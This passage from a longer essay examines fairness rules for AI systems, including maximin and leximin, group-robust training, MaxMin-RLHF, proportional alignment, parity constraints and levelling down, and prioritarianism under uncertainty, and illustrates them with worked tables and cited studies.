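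John Rawls gave the best-known argument for a rule of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or aims in life. He thought they would accept inequalities in income and wealth only if those inequalities made the worst-off group as well off as possible. He reasoned that it makes sense for them to secure the highest minimum because they have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any position, they can't undo the choice, and some outcomes would be intolerable. They also have to choose principles they could live with. A utilitarian scheme might require the worst-off to accept poor prospects so that people who already have more can gain, and Rawls doubted that they would do so willingly. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue that someone with an equal chance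 of being anyone would instead choose the highest average utility.

Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, such as its tax system and property law. It compares the lifetime prospects of broad groups, and it applies only once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. In 1974 he wrote that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. His argument therefore does not directly support a triage system or a chatbot that puts the lowest score first. It may carry over to a system that works like an institution, such as one that administers a country's welfare benefits and lets nobody opt out, but a developer who uses maximin elsewhere needs a different reason.

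### Maximin as a limit, and the problem of ties

The isoelastic function approaches maximin as ε grows because it raises each person's level to the power 1 − ε, which makes the lowest level dominate the sum. At ε = 10, a person at 4 contributes almost two million times as much to the sum as a person at 20. For two options from the earlier example, the table gives the level that, if both people had it, would be as good as the option itself.

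| ε | (6, 16) | (4, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 8.73 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 6.48 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 6.09 | 4.06 |

Both columns approach the lower person's level. With n people and ε above 1, the equivalent level is at least the lowest level and at most n^(1/(ε−1)) times the lowest level. This multiple approaches 1 as ε grows, but slowly in a large population. For a million people, it is still 4.6 at ε = 10. A weight that looks extreme between two people can therefore be far from maximin when many people are better off.

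Unlike the isoelastic function, maximin ranks (4, 20) and (4, 30) as equally good, although the second is better for one person and worse for nobody. Amartya Sen suggested fixing this defect with a rule now called leximin, which compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Leximin satisfies the Pareto principle and ranks (4, 30) higher. However, it violates continuity, as mentioned earlier. It ranks (4, 1,000) above (4, 20), but (4, 20) above (3.999, 1,000).

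Neither rule limits what the better-off can lose. If one person is at 4 and a million others are at 100, both rules would lower the million to 5 to raise the one person to 4.01. Rawls replied that he didn't intend his principle for such abstract possibilities, because in a well-ordered society the prospects of different groups tend to rise together. That is a reasonable reply about institutions, but nothing guarantees the same pattern among the options open to a training algorithm, which will select an extreme trade if one is available and scores highest.

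### Training against the highest loss

Machine learning usually measures errors, called losses, instead of benefits, so maximin becomes minimax, which makes the highest group loss as low as possible. The standard method is a loop:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train the model to minimise the weighted average of the groups' losses.
3. Measure each group's loss.
4. Raise the weight of the group with the highest loss, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

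Suppose a clinic wants to predict how long appointments will take, and 80% of its patients need 10 minutes while 20% need 20 minutes. The model can only predict one length for everyone, and its loss is the square of the error in minutes, so the best prediction is the weighted average of 10 and 20. In each round, the clinic doubles the weight of the worse-served group and then rescales the weights.

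| | Weights (short, long) | Prediction | Loss, short | Loss, long | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80, 0.20 | 12 minutes | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Round 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 13.3 minutes | 11.1 | 44.4 | 17.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 15 minutes | 25 | 25 | 25 |

After two rounds the losses are equal, and any other prediction would make one of them higher. The highest loss has fallen from 64 to 25, while the average has risen from 16 to 25. Each patient who needs a long appointment now counts four times as much as each patient who needs a short one. That is the ratio that equalises the losses, and nobody chose it. Practical versions increase the weight in smaller steps, because doubling it would usually overshoot.

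The method was well established before developers applied it to language models. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues popularised it for neural networks in 2019, under the name group distributionally robust optimisation. They also found that a large network can fit its training data so closely that every group's training loss is near zero, which leaves the loop nothing to correct even if one group does badly on new data. Strongly limiting how closely the network fits the data helped.

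A more basic problem is that a group's loss can be high because its data are bad. Suppose the lengths recorded for the clinic's long appointments vary randomly around 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. This adds 100 to that group's loss whatever the model predicts. The minimax prediction is then 20 minutes, the same as if the other 80% of patients weren't in the data.

Systematic errors can do more damage. If staff record half of the long appointments as 40 minutes instead of 20, the minimax prediction rises from 15 to 22.5 minutes, which is worse for both groups than a prediction of 20. The same mistake would raise the ordinary average only from 12 to 14.

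One remedy for random noise is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss the model could achieve if it served only that group. In the first case, this brings the prediction back to 15 minutes. The subtraction doesn't correct systematic errors, and it can discount errors caused by poor service. For example, if a clinic keeps careless records for one group, it removes the resulting errors from that group's loss as if they were unavoidable.

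The loop also compares group averages, so it gives a badly served person extra weight only if their group is doing badly, which leaves out people with unusual needs in well-served groups.

### One reward model for each group

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons to train a single reward model, which scores responses. The model learns an average of the groups' choices, weighted by their shares of the data, so small groups have little influence on it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the mismatch between this model and a group's own preferences. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

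They measured the effect with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the pooled model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but the developer has to choose the number of groups. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. It then trains the language model to maximise

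min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_u(x, y) is group u's reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses of the model π. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts π to raise that group's reward.

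In a small test on film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Standard RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Three tests with a larger language model measured how often its answers beat those of the starting model. With equal-sized groups, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two groups' win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points compared with standard RLHF. It also raised the higher win rate each time. The results are encouraging but weak, because GPT-4 judged answers to only 50 prompts and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

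Defining "lowest reward" is a more serious difficulty. Reward models learn only from differences between rewards. The probability that a group prefers one response to another depends on how much higher the first scores, so adding 5 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. But it can change which group has the lowest reward, and so whose preferences the model is trained to satisfy. This is again the problem of where to put the zero of the scale, and here the data can't determine it.

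Even with a common scale, the group with the lowest reward may not be disadvantaged in any ordinary sense. It might, for example, be people who like short film reviews. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) argues that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over possible responses. That can't be true for every choice of zero, because moving a group's zero changes its reward but not the spread of its preferences. Where it does hold, maximin gives priority to the people who care least which response they get. A developer who wants to help disadvantaged users would have to identify them another way, such as by income, disability or how well the system serves their language.

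### When the worst-off group is also small

Training a separate reward model for each group leaves small groups with little data. If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and a group supplies 1% of them, that group's model has 100 to learn from. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. The algorithm may then give the group absolute priority while optimizing for a mistaken estimate of what its members want.

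Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with different group sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the data. This threshold comes from one small model and two artificial groups, so it isn't a general constant. The theory also suggests that the number of comparisons matters more than the percentage, and a group that supplies 1% of ten million comparisons still supplies 100,000.

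Their fix assumes that groups share some preferences. For instance, nearly everyone wants a correct answer to a maths problem, even if people disagree about how long the explanation should be. The method learns a common set of traits from everyone's data, then learns how much each group cares about each trait. The second step still needs the small group's own data, but only to estimate 2 numbers in the film test and 16 in a maths test, instead of a whole reward model.

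The table shows how well the resulting responses satisfied the minority. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority mostly wanted positive reviews but also preferred them short. In the maths test, the majority mainly wanted brief answers, and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones.

| Minority's share of data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared traits |
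|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Maximin training with the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.42 on maths. On film reviews, the repair helped at every minority size, especially at 1%. On maths, it helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. A plausible explanation is that borrowing from the majority helps when a group has almost no data but distorts its preferences when it has enough. MaxMin-RLHF's maths score was lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that the training was unstable and that small differences in the table mean little.

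Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. In the researchers' analysis, the number of comparisons sufficient to identify it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the gap between groups, so halving the gap multiplies that number by 16.

### Maximin as a limit on harm

A developer can also protect the worst-off by setting a floor on each person's welfare. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' formulation, the developer chooses the model that maximises the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, provided that each person n gets at least bₙ. They measure welfare relative to a model that picks between responses at random, so a floor of 0 means that nobody does worse than they would by chance. A different floor might let each person lose no more than 5% of the most they could gain from any model.

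They prove that the best model under such floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, in which anyone whose floor affects the result gets extra weight. In the earlier two-person example, suppose a system can mix the options (6, 16) and (4, 20) by using each for some share of its decisions. Without a floor it always uses (4, 20), which has the higher total. If A must get at least 5, it uses each option half the time, which gives (5, 18). B loses two units for each unit A gains, so the floor acts like a weight of 2 on A and 1 on B. If A's floor is 4 or less, A gets no extra weight.

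The floor rule becomes maximin when everyone's floor is the highest level that the system can guarantee to all of them. It then also breaks ties, but differently from leximin. Leximin ranks (4, 10, 10) above (4, 6, 30) because the second worst-off person does better, while the floor rule with equal weights ranks (4, 6, 30) higher because its total is larger.

A floor below the maximin level avoids the most extreme trades. It stops giving someone additional weight once that person reaches the floor, so it won't bring a million people down from 100 to 5 to raise one person from 4 to 4.01 unless the developer sets the floor above 4. Each equal increase in the floor also causes a loss at least as large as the one before, which gives the developer a way to judge when to stop. Unlike maximin, though, this approach requires the developer to choose a floor.

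The researchers tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Some of them did worse than chance under standard RLHF, and some did so even when the model maximised total welfare. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for this reduction, and everyone else would have gained if those few had been left out of the data.

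When the worst-off person comes first, an error in the model's estimate of one person's preferences can make the outcome worse for everyone else. Some people in the study had compared as few as 20 pairs of responses. When the researchers used two random halves of each person's data to estimate how much each participant affected the others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

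They also studied data on kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and trolley problems, in which people choose whom a vehicle should spare. For these and for chatbot responses, they calculated how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship, a rule that picks a participant at random for each decision and does what that person would choose. The rule fell short of the highest possible total welfare by 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food and 41.8% for trolley problems. People mostly agreed about which features should count in a patient's or charity's favour and disagreed about how much, but they often wanted opposite things in the trolley problems. These figures measure the welfare lost by sharing out influence, not by using maximin.

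In the kidney data, participants chose between patients, and "welfare" means how closely the decisions match a participant's views. A floor would therefore protect participants from decisions they strongly disagree with, but it would do nothing for a patient who doesn't get a kidney. Any system that learns from third parties' judgements has this gap, even if it puts the worst-off participant first.

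### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that a group's influence should match its size. Under population-proportional alignment, if a share w of people like a response best, the model should give that response with probability at least α × w. Here α measures how close the model comes to proportionality, with α = 1 meaning exact proportionality.

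The contrast with maximin is clearest with only two responses, X and Y, where each person gains one unit from their favourite and nothing from the other. The table leaves out any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Rule | Chance of X if 60% prefer it | Chance of X if 99% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional | 60% | 99% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% |

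Maximin ignores group size, so 1% of users get their way half the time. That may be right if the 1% are in serious need, but it is hard to defend if they just prefer a different tone. Maximin also rewards anyone who can persuade the developer to treat them as a separate group.

Proportional alignment doesn't require the developer to identify groups. For each response, the algorithm finds the rival that does best against it and records the share of people who still prefer the response to that rival. This share is an upper limit on the share who like the response best. The algorithm picks each response with probability proportional to its upper limit. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information for perfect proportional alignment, and the researchers prove that with M responses no method can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

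With the film rankings of 1,297 people, the method reached an α of 0.49, so each of the 20 films was recommended at least about half as often as exact proportionality would require. Standard RLHF scored 0 because it always recommended the film with the highest reward. But people preferred the RLHF recommendation to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. When language models answered questions about favourite colours, proportionality lowered the win rate against the starting model from 86% to 62%. On a more realistic set of prompts, it lowered the rate by about one percentage point, with modest gains in α.

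The method also limits manipulation. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite response above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. This guarantee is loose for small groups, since a 1% group could still reach 50.5%. In the film test, the average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of the method that leaned slightly towards popular films.

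Unlike maximin, proportional alignment gives no priority to people who are worse off. It counts first choices and ignores how much people would lose by getting something else. If 1% of users need plain language to understand medical advice at all, and the rest slightly prefer technical terms, the 1% get an answer they can use about one time in a hundred. Maximin would do far more for them, provided the reward models recorded how much they would lose.

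## Requiring equal results between groups

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning leaves the objective as it is and restricts the results instead. The developer picks a rate, such as the share of applicants a model approves, and trains the model to

minimise prediction error, subject to |r_A − r_B| ≤ δ

where r_A and r_B are the rates for two groups and δ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. This is a parity constraint. With δ = 0 the two rates have to be equal, and a large enough δ has no effect.

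### Two definitions of parity

Demographic parity requires the model to give a favourable decision to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal shares only among the people who qualify for a favourable decision. *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) gives counts for an imagined algorithm that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending to help with parole decisions.

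| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Wouldn't reoffend, rated low risk | 280 | 50 |
| Wouldn't reoffend, rated high risk | 30 | 10 |
| Would reoffend, rated low risk | 20 | 50 |
| Would reoffend, rated high risk | 270 | 90 |
| Total | 600 | 200 |

Half of each group gets a low-risk rating, so the algorithm satisfies demographic parity. But among prisoners who wouldn't reoffend, 90% of the white prisoners and 83% of the black prisoners get that rating, so it fails equality of opportunity. (Leben applies the term to correct high-risk ratings, where the gap is 93% to 64%, but says the name works better for beneficial decisions.)

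The algorithm is also correct for 90% of the prisoners it rates high risk in each group. The company Northpointe used this kind of equality to defend COMPAS, a real risk-assessment tool. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias because it wrongly flagged black defendants more often. With numbers like Leben's, both could be correct.

A model usually can't satisfy every definition. In the example, 52% of white prisoners and 30% of black prisoners wouldn't reoffend. A perfect algorithm would rate exactly those people low risk, which satisfies equality of opportunity but misses demographic parity by 22 percentage points. Demographic parity is easier to defend if the gap comes from past injustice or biased records. Equality of opportunity fits better if the records are sound and a person's claim depends on whether they qualify.

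### The case for parity

Leben classes parity with rights-based theories. If members of two groups have an equal claim to a correct decision, better decisions for one group don't make up for worse decisions for the other. A weighted sum always lets gains for one group offset losses for the other at some rate, whereas a constraint sets a limit that no gain in accuracy can override.

Parity is also easy to check. An auditor needs the decisions and each person's group. Checking equality of opportunity also requires a record of who turned out to be qualified. Nobody has to estimate η or defend a choice of zero point on a well-being scale, which helps a regulator who doesn't trust a developer's estimates of how much people benefit.

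However, parity measures contain assumptions about well-being. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, show that the standard measures compare groups' average utilities, using particular values for the utility of each outcome. Demographic parity treats a favourable decision as worth the same to everyone who gets it. If a bank applies equality of opportunity to loans, it assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and it ignores what happens to borrowers who default. These assumptions may be acceptable, but the bank makes them even if it never measures anyone's well-being.

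### Constraints, weights and implied weights

A constraint that changes the result raises the model's training loss. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, calculates the constraint's "shadow price", the amount by which this loss would fall if the developer allowed a slightly larger gap between groups. A developer could instead set the trade-off directly, by subtracting a penalty for the gap from the model's accuracy score. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends this approach using Harsanyi's theorem, with measures of accuracy and fairness taking the place of people. He concludes that anyone who cares about several such measures should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but that choosing the weights requires moral argument.

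Weighting a gap between groups, unlike weighting people, can favour a change that harms some people and benefits nobody. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a long work history, which means 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If it also required a degree, it would approve 40 men and 25 women. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15, but 20 men and 5 women would lose their loans and nobody would gain one. If a loan benefits everyone who gets it, any positive weights on people favour requiring only the work history, but a 15-point limit on the gap forbids it.

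If the two rules are equally accurate, a weighted sum of accuracy and parity also favours the one with the smaller gap. Harsanyi's Pareto premise no longer protects people when it is applied to measures instead of people. An option then counts as better if one measure improves and none gets worse, even if every affected applicant loses out.

Hu and Chen's method can infer weights for any classifier, but their proof takes the number of favourable decisions as fixed. The degree rule's 65 loans can be the best way to hand out 65 loans under some weights, but that doesn't justify choosing it over the original rule, which hands out 90.

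We can also learn little about yes-or-no decisions from the inferred weights, because the weights depend only on what each person would gain from approval, not on whom the classifier approved. Weight times gain is the same for everyone, so approving any group of the same size gives the same weighted total. If we assume that a lender maximised a weighted sum, we can infer from its decisions only that each successful applicant's weighted gain was at least as large as each unsuccessful applicant's. For instance, if someone who would gain 1 unit gets a loan ahead of someone who would gain 2, the first person's weight must be at least twice the second's.

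### How a tighter constraint can hurt both groups

Hu and Chen's main result concerns what happens as a developer reduces the tolerance. They study support vector machines, which draw a straight boundary through the data and approve the people on one side. Their constraint limits the gap between the groups' average distances from the boundary. This is a common substitute for limiting the gap in approvals because it is easier to optimise. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get approved.

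A small reduction in the tolerance moves the decision boundary, raising the model's loss and improving its measured fairness, but every applicant gets the same decision as before. A larger reduction moves the boundary past some applicants, who can be in either group and can gain or lose approval. Some lose approval without anyone else gaining it, and after several such losses both groups can have fewer approvals than before.

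Training doesn't prevent this because it minimises loss and doesn't reward approvals. It selects the boundary with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraint, even if another would narrow the gap by approving more people from the disadvantaged group. Hu and Chen prove that a developer who always prefers the tighter constraint will violate the Pareto principle.

They tested this on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records often used to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. As they tightened the constraint between men and women, each group's approvals sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Some of the stricter models were worse than looser ones by the Pareto principle, so choosing them would be the same mistake as picking (5, 12) over (6, 16) in the earlier two-person example.

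The result is a good reason not to treat a smaller gap as an improvement in itself. But it compares one tolerance with another, so it doesn't show that parity constraints usually do harm, and women could still do better under some constraint than under none. A prediction that someone earns more than $50,000 also isn't a benefit, so the test only shows what could happen if a lender or employer used such predictions to make decisions.

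### The levelling-down critique

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down, reaching equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served one. They blame the way researchers measure fairness. If the only measure is how performance is distributed between groups, the distribution is all that anyone can correct. They call this tendency "strict egalitarianism by default". They also find that researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down, and propose a framework based on harms instead.

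The objection is strongest when one group can lose something without another gaining it. If a screening model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another, a developer can reach parity by making it miss 20% in both, which helps nobody. By contrast, if a university fills all of its 100 places, admitting fewer people from one group means admitting more from the others, so parity can't reduce the number of places for every group.

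One reply is that parity measures are for diagnosis. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, read them as checks for structural injustice between groups. A gap in missed cancers would then be a reason to find out why the model does worse for one group, not to miss more cancers in the other. This is a good defence of measuring gaps, but not of training a model to close them by any available means.

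Hertweck and colleagues also question "levelling up", an alternative that requires every group to reach some minimum. It does not specify what has to reach the minimum, just as equality does not specify what should be equal. For cancer screening, it could be the detection rate, access to treatment or survival. They add that levelling down can still occur if a developer requires the same share of each group to be above a threshold, because that share could fall in every group.

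Another reply is that developers should collect better data for the badly served group instead of making the model worse for everyone else. This is often the best option, but Baumann and colleagues point out that it may not be enough, because better data can still reflect inequalities in society. A developer who keeps a parity constraint can add a floor for each group, set at the result that group would get without the constraint. No group can then end up worse off on that measure, although the gap may be impossible to close completely.

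### Replacing equality with other patterns

Baumann and colleagues propose a framework in which equality is one option among several. The designer chooses how to measure the benefit of a decision, which groups to compare, and what gives people an equal claim to the benefit. The last choice is a "pattern of justice", which determines what counts as a fair distribution. If U_A and U_B are the average utilities of two groups' members with equal claims, the patterns are:

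| Pattern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | U_A = U_B |
| Maximin | Make the lower of U_A and U_B as high as possible |
| Prioritarian | Make k × (lower average) + (higher average) as high as possible, with k > 1 |
| Sufficientarian | U_A ≥ t and U_B ≥ t, for a chosen minimum t |

The "prioritarian" formula gives the worse-off group k times the weight of the other group, however far apart they are. It is therefore closer to Buchak's rank weights, applied to groups, and isn't a priority weight in the sense used above.

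Their example is a drug that cures cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. On a scale where a year in full health is worth 1, the next year is worth 1 to a patient who takes the drug and has no side effects, 0.2 to one who takes it and has them, and 0.6 to one who goes untreated. So the drug is worth taking only if a patient's chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. In their example, that chance is generally lower for a minority group.

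Suppose a hospital has 100 majority patients and 100 minority patients. A drug has a 90% chance of causing no side effects in 60 of the majority patients and 30 of the minority patients, and a 20% chance in everyone else. The hospital could treat the 60 majority and 30 minority patients who are likely to benefit, 45 patients in each group, or 30 in each group. It could also treat only 40 majority patients and spend the savings on a test that finds seven more minority patients who can take the drug safely.

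| Option | Patients treated | Healthy years | Gap in years | Lower figure | Prioritarian score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone likely to benefit | 60, 30 | 79.2, 69.6 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 288.0 |
| 45 in each group | 45, 45 | 74.4, 66.0 | 8.4 | 66.0 | 272.4 |
| 30 in each group | 30, 30 | 69.6, 69.6 | 0 | 69.6 | 278.4 |
| Fewer treated, more tested | 40, 37 | 72.8, 72.4 | 0.4 | 72.4 | 290.0 |

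Demographic parity allows only the options that treat equal numbers of patients in each group. Treating 45 in each group leaves both groups worse off than treating everyone likely to benefit, because the hospital has to give the drug to 15 minority patients whom the drug will probably harm. Measuring health instead of treatment avoids that mistake, but strict equality then means treating 30 in each group, so the majority loses 9.6 healthy years and the minority gains nothing.

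Maximin selects the testing option. The prioritarian formula also selects it when k = 3, but for k below about 2.3 it selects treating everyone likely to benefit. A minimum of 70 healthy years also leaves only the testing option, while a minimum of 65 permits all four options, including the one that harms both groups. A sufficientarian therefore needs another rule for choosing among the options that meet the minimum.

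*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) starts instead from the isoelastic function and examines which kinds of parity, if any, result from maximising it, so parity has to follow from a view about people's welfare.

### The frontier between fairness and performance

Fairness often requires the decision-maker to give up some performance. The Pareto frontier shows the best performance that any decision rule can reach at each level of fairness. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for yes-or-no decisions, every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to each person's probability of success, such as the probability of repaying a loan. The cut-off can differ between groups. The proof covers parity and the other three patterns, and it holds for any training method.

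The idea behind the proof is that if a rule isn't a cut-off, the developer can change who gets approved within one group so that the decision-maker does better while the group's average utility stays the same. The fairness score depends only on the groups' average utilities, so it doesn't change either, and the original rule can't have been on the frontier.

In some cases, the rule approves people with low probabilities of success ahead of people with high ones. Wilms and Heitz show this with an artificial population in which a positive decision, such as a medical treatment, does as much good if it is correct as harm if it is wrong. A patient benefits on average only if the probability of success is above 50%, but the decision-maker gains from treating anyone above 33%. As the permitted gap between the groups shrinks, the best rule raises one group's cut-off to 42%, which spares some patients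 a treatment likely to harm them. It lowers the other group's cut-off to zero, so everyone in that group is treated. To bring the gap below 0.18, it then denies treatment to the members of that group who are most likely to benefit.

These cut-offs narrow the gap partly by harming people in the better-off group, so levelling down can occur even on the frontier. The frontier is Pareto-optimal only for the decision-maker's performance and the fairness score, so a rule on it can leave patients worse off than they need to be. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies fairness constraints that make some subgroups significantly worse off. A maximin or prioritarian score can't rise when the better-off group loses and the other group gains nothing.

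Wilms and Heitz also used the Adult dataset to compare their method with an earlier one that had no access to people's group membership. Separate cut-offs for each group gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and the gap in approvals. When the gap was 5 percentage points, the earlier method had learned to approximate separate cut-offs, presumably from other information that correlates with group membership. Removing group membership from the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the groups alike. Wilms and Heitz call this observation anecdotal, and they tested only the gap in approvals, so their comparison doesn't show how maximin or the other patterns would perform on real data. Their theorem allows only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover requirements to equalise two error rates at once.

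The frontier could still be useful to an auditor, because its position depends on how probabilities of success are distributed within each group, and that distribution is easier to estimate than an accurate prediction for every individual. If a system falls well short of the frontier, its developer could have narrowed the gap without losing performance, though perhaps only by using separate cut-offs that the law may not allow.

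## Priority when outcomes are uncertain

The priority weights described so far apply to known levels of well-being. A system that acts on predictions has to choose before it knows where anyone will end up, so its designer must decide which levels to use. Ex ante priority applies the function g to the level each person can expect. Ex post priority applies g to the levels people may end up with, adds up the results for each possible outcome, and then averages over the outcomes:

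ex ante value = sum of g(each person's expected level)

ex post value = expected value of the sum of g(each person's final level)

Suppose a system is choosing for two people. Option 1 leaves both at 5 for certain. Option 2 is a coin toss that leaves one of them at 9.4 and the other at 1, so each has an expected value of 5.2. Let g be the square root, which gives the same rankings as the isoelastic function with ε = 0.5.

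| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected level of each person | 5 | 5.2 |
| Ex ante priority | 4.47 | 4.56 |
| Ex post priority | 4.47 | 4.07 |

Both people have a better prospect under option 2, so ex ante priority selects it. Ex post priority rejects it because one of them is sure to end up at 1, and that person's fall from 5 outweighs the other's rise from 5 to 9.4.

Ex ante priority ignores the inequality that is sure to follow the toss. If the system could choose (9.4, 1) or (1, 9.4) directly, the ex ante score would be 4.07 and option 1 would be better. The toss therefore ranks above option 1 even though both of its possible results rank below option 1. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, reports Roger Crisp's suggestion that prioritarians should accept this consequence, but calls it too radical.

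Ex ante priority also causes problems when choices are made in sequence. Suppose that after the toss the system can still move both people to 5. The outcome of the toss is now known, so ex ante priority favours moving them. The system would choose the toss and then undo its result, leaving each person with 5, when keeping the result would have given each an expected 5.2. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto* that ex ante priority in general permits sequences of choices that worsen everyone's expectations. Critics find much the same fault in ex post priority.

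The attraction of ex ante priority is clearest when two people need something that only one can have. Parfit imagines that doctors can save either Jack or Jill, who are alike in every relevant way. Whoever they save will live to 80, and the other will die at 40. Many people think the doctors should toss a coin instead of simply picking Jack. Ex post priority is indifferent, since one person lives to 80 and the other dies at 40 either way. Ex ante priority favours the coin, because it gives both a life expectancy of 60. (A system that recalculated after the toss would recommend tossing again, so it would need a rule for when to stop.)

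Neither version treats inequality as bad in itself. If the coin in option 2 left both people at 9.4 or both at 1, they would always be equally well off, but neither version's score would change. Broome has criticised prioritarianism for ignoring this difference. Rabinowicz thinks this is the right result for a prioritarian, because a benefit to one person should count the same however others fare.

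### A gamble that is good for one person

Ex post priority has a different problem, which is easiest to see when a choice affects only one person. With the square-root function, 5 for certain scores 2.24, while an even chance of 9.4 or 1 scores 2.03. The system would refuse someone a gamble that is good for her, even though nobody else would gain from the refusal.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) built a well-known objection on cases like this in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In their main example, a person has an even chance of developing one of two impairments. The very severe one would leave her unable even to sit up for much of the time, and the slight one would limit how far she can walk. She has to take one of two treatments before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. One would make the very severe impairment merely severe, and the other would cure the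 slight one. She is indifferent between the treatments, so they have the same expected value for her.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her could also reasonably be indifferent between the two treatments. An ex post prioritarian has to choose the one for the very severe impairment, even if the other would be slightly better for her in expectation.

They then imagine a group of people, half of whom will develop each impairment. Here they agree with prioritarians that the very severe impairment should come first, and they cite survey evidence that others do too. They think the cases differ because one person's possible loss can be worth risking for her own possible gain, but not in the same way for someone else's. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*, argues that prioritarians overlook two things: the justification we could give a single person,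 that we did what was best for her given the risks, and the way different people's claims compete.

Porter replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that the judgement about the single person isn't compelling. He doesn't find it counterintuitive to protect her from a life spent almost entirely in bed, even if she would slightly prefer the other treatment. He also notes that a separate study his opponents cite about one-person cases doesn't clearly show which treatment people think a stranger should choose.

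Parfit adds that when we have to decide for an unconscious person and don't know what she would want, we may have a duty to be more cautious than she would need to be for herself. If she can tell us what she wants, respect for her autonomy can outweigh priority. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* also uses autonomy to explain why one-person cases seem different. Only prioritarians who accept other moral principles besides priority can give this reply, and a system can use it only if it asks people what they prefer.

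Otsuka and Voorhoeve have a second argument, which allows for some caution in one-person cases. In Parfit's version, Jack is 40 and ill. One treatment would let him live to 70, and a riskier one gives him an even chance of living to 90 or to 60. Suppose a prioritarian's weights make the riskier treatment only just better. (If his level is the age he reaches, this takes an ε of just under 3.5.)

Suppose that Jill, also 40, needs treatment too. The safe option lets both live to 70. The risky option gives an even chance that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible gain and loss are the same size as before, so ex post priority still narrowly favours the risky option. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think choosing it would now be wrong, because Jack bears the risk while only Jill can gain.

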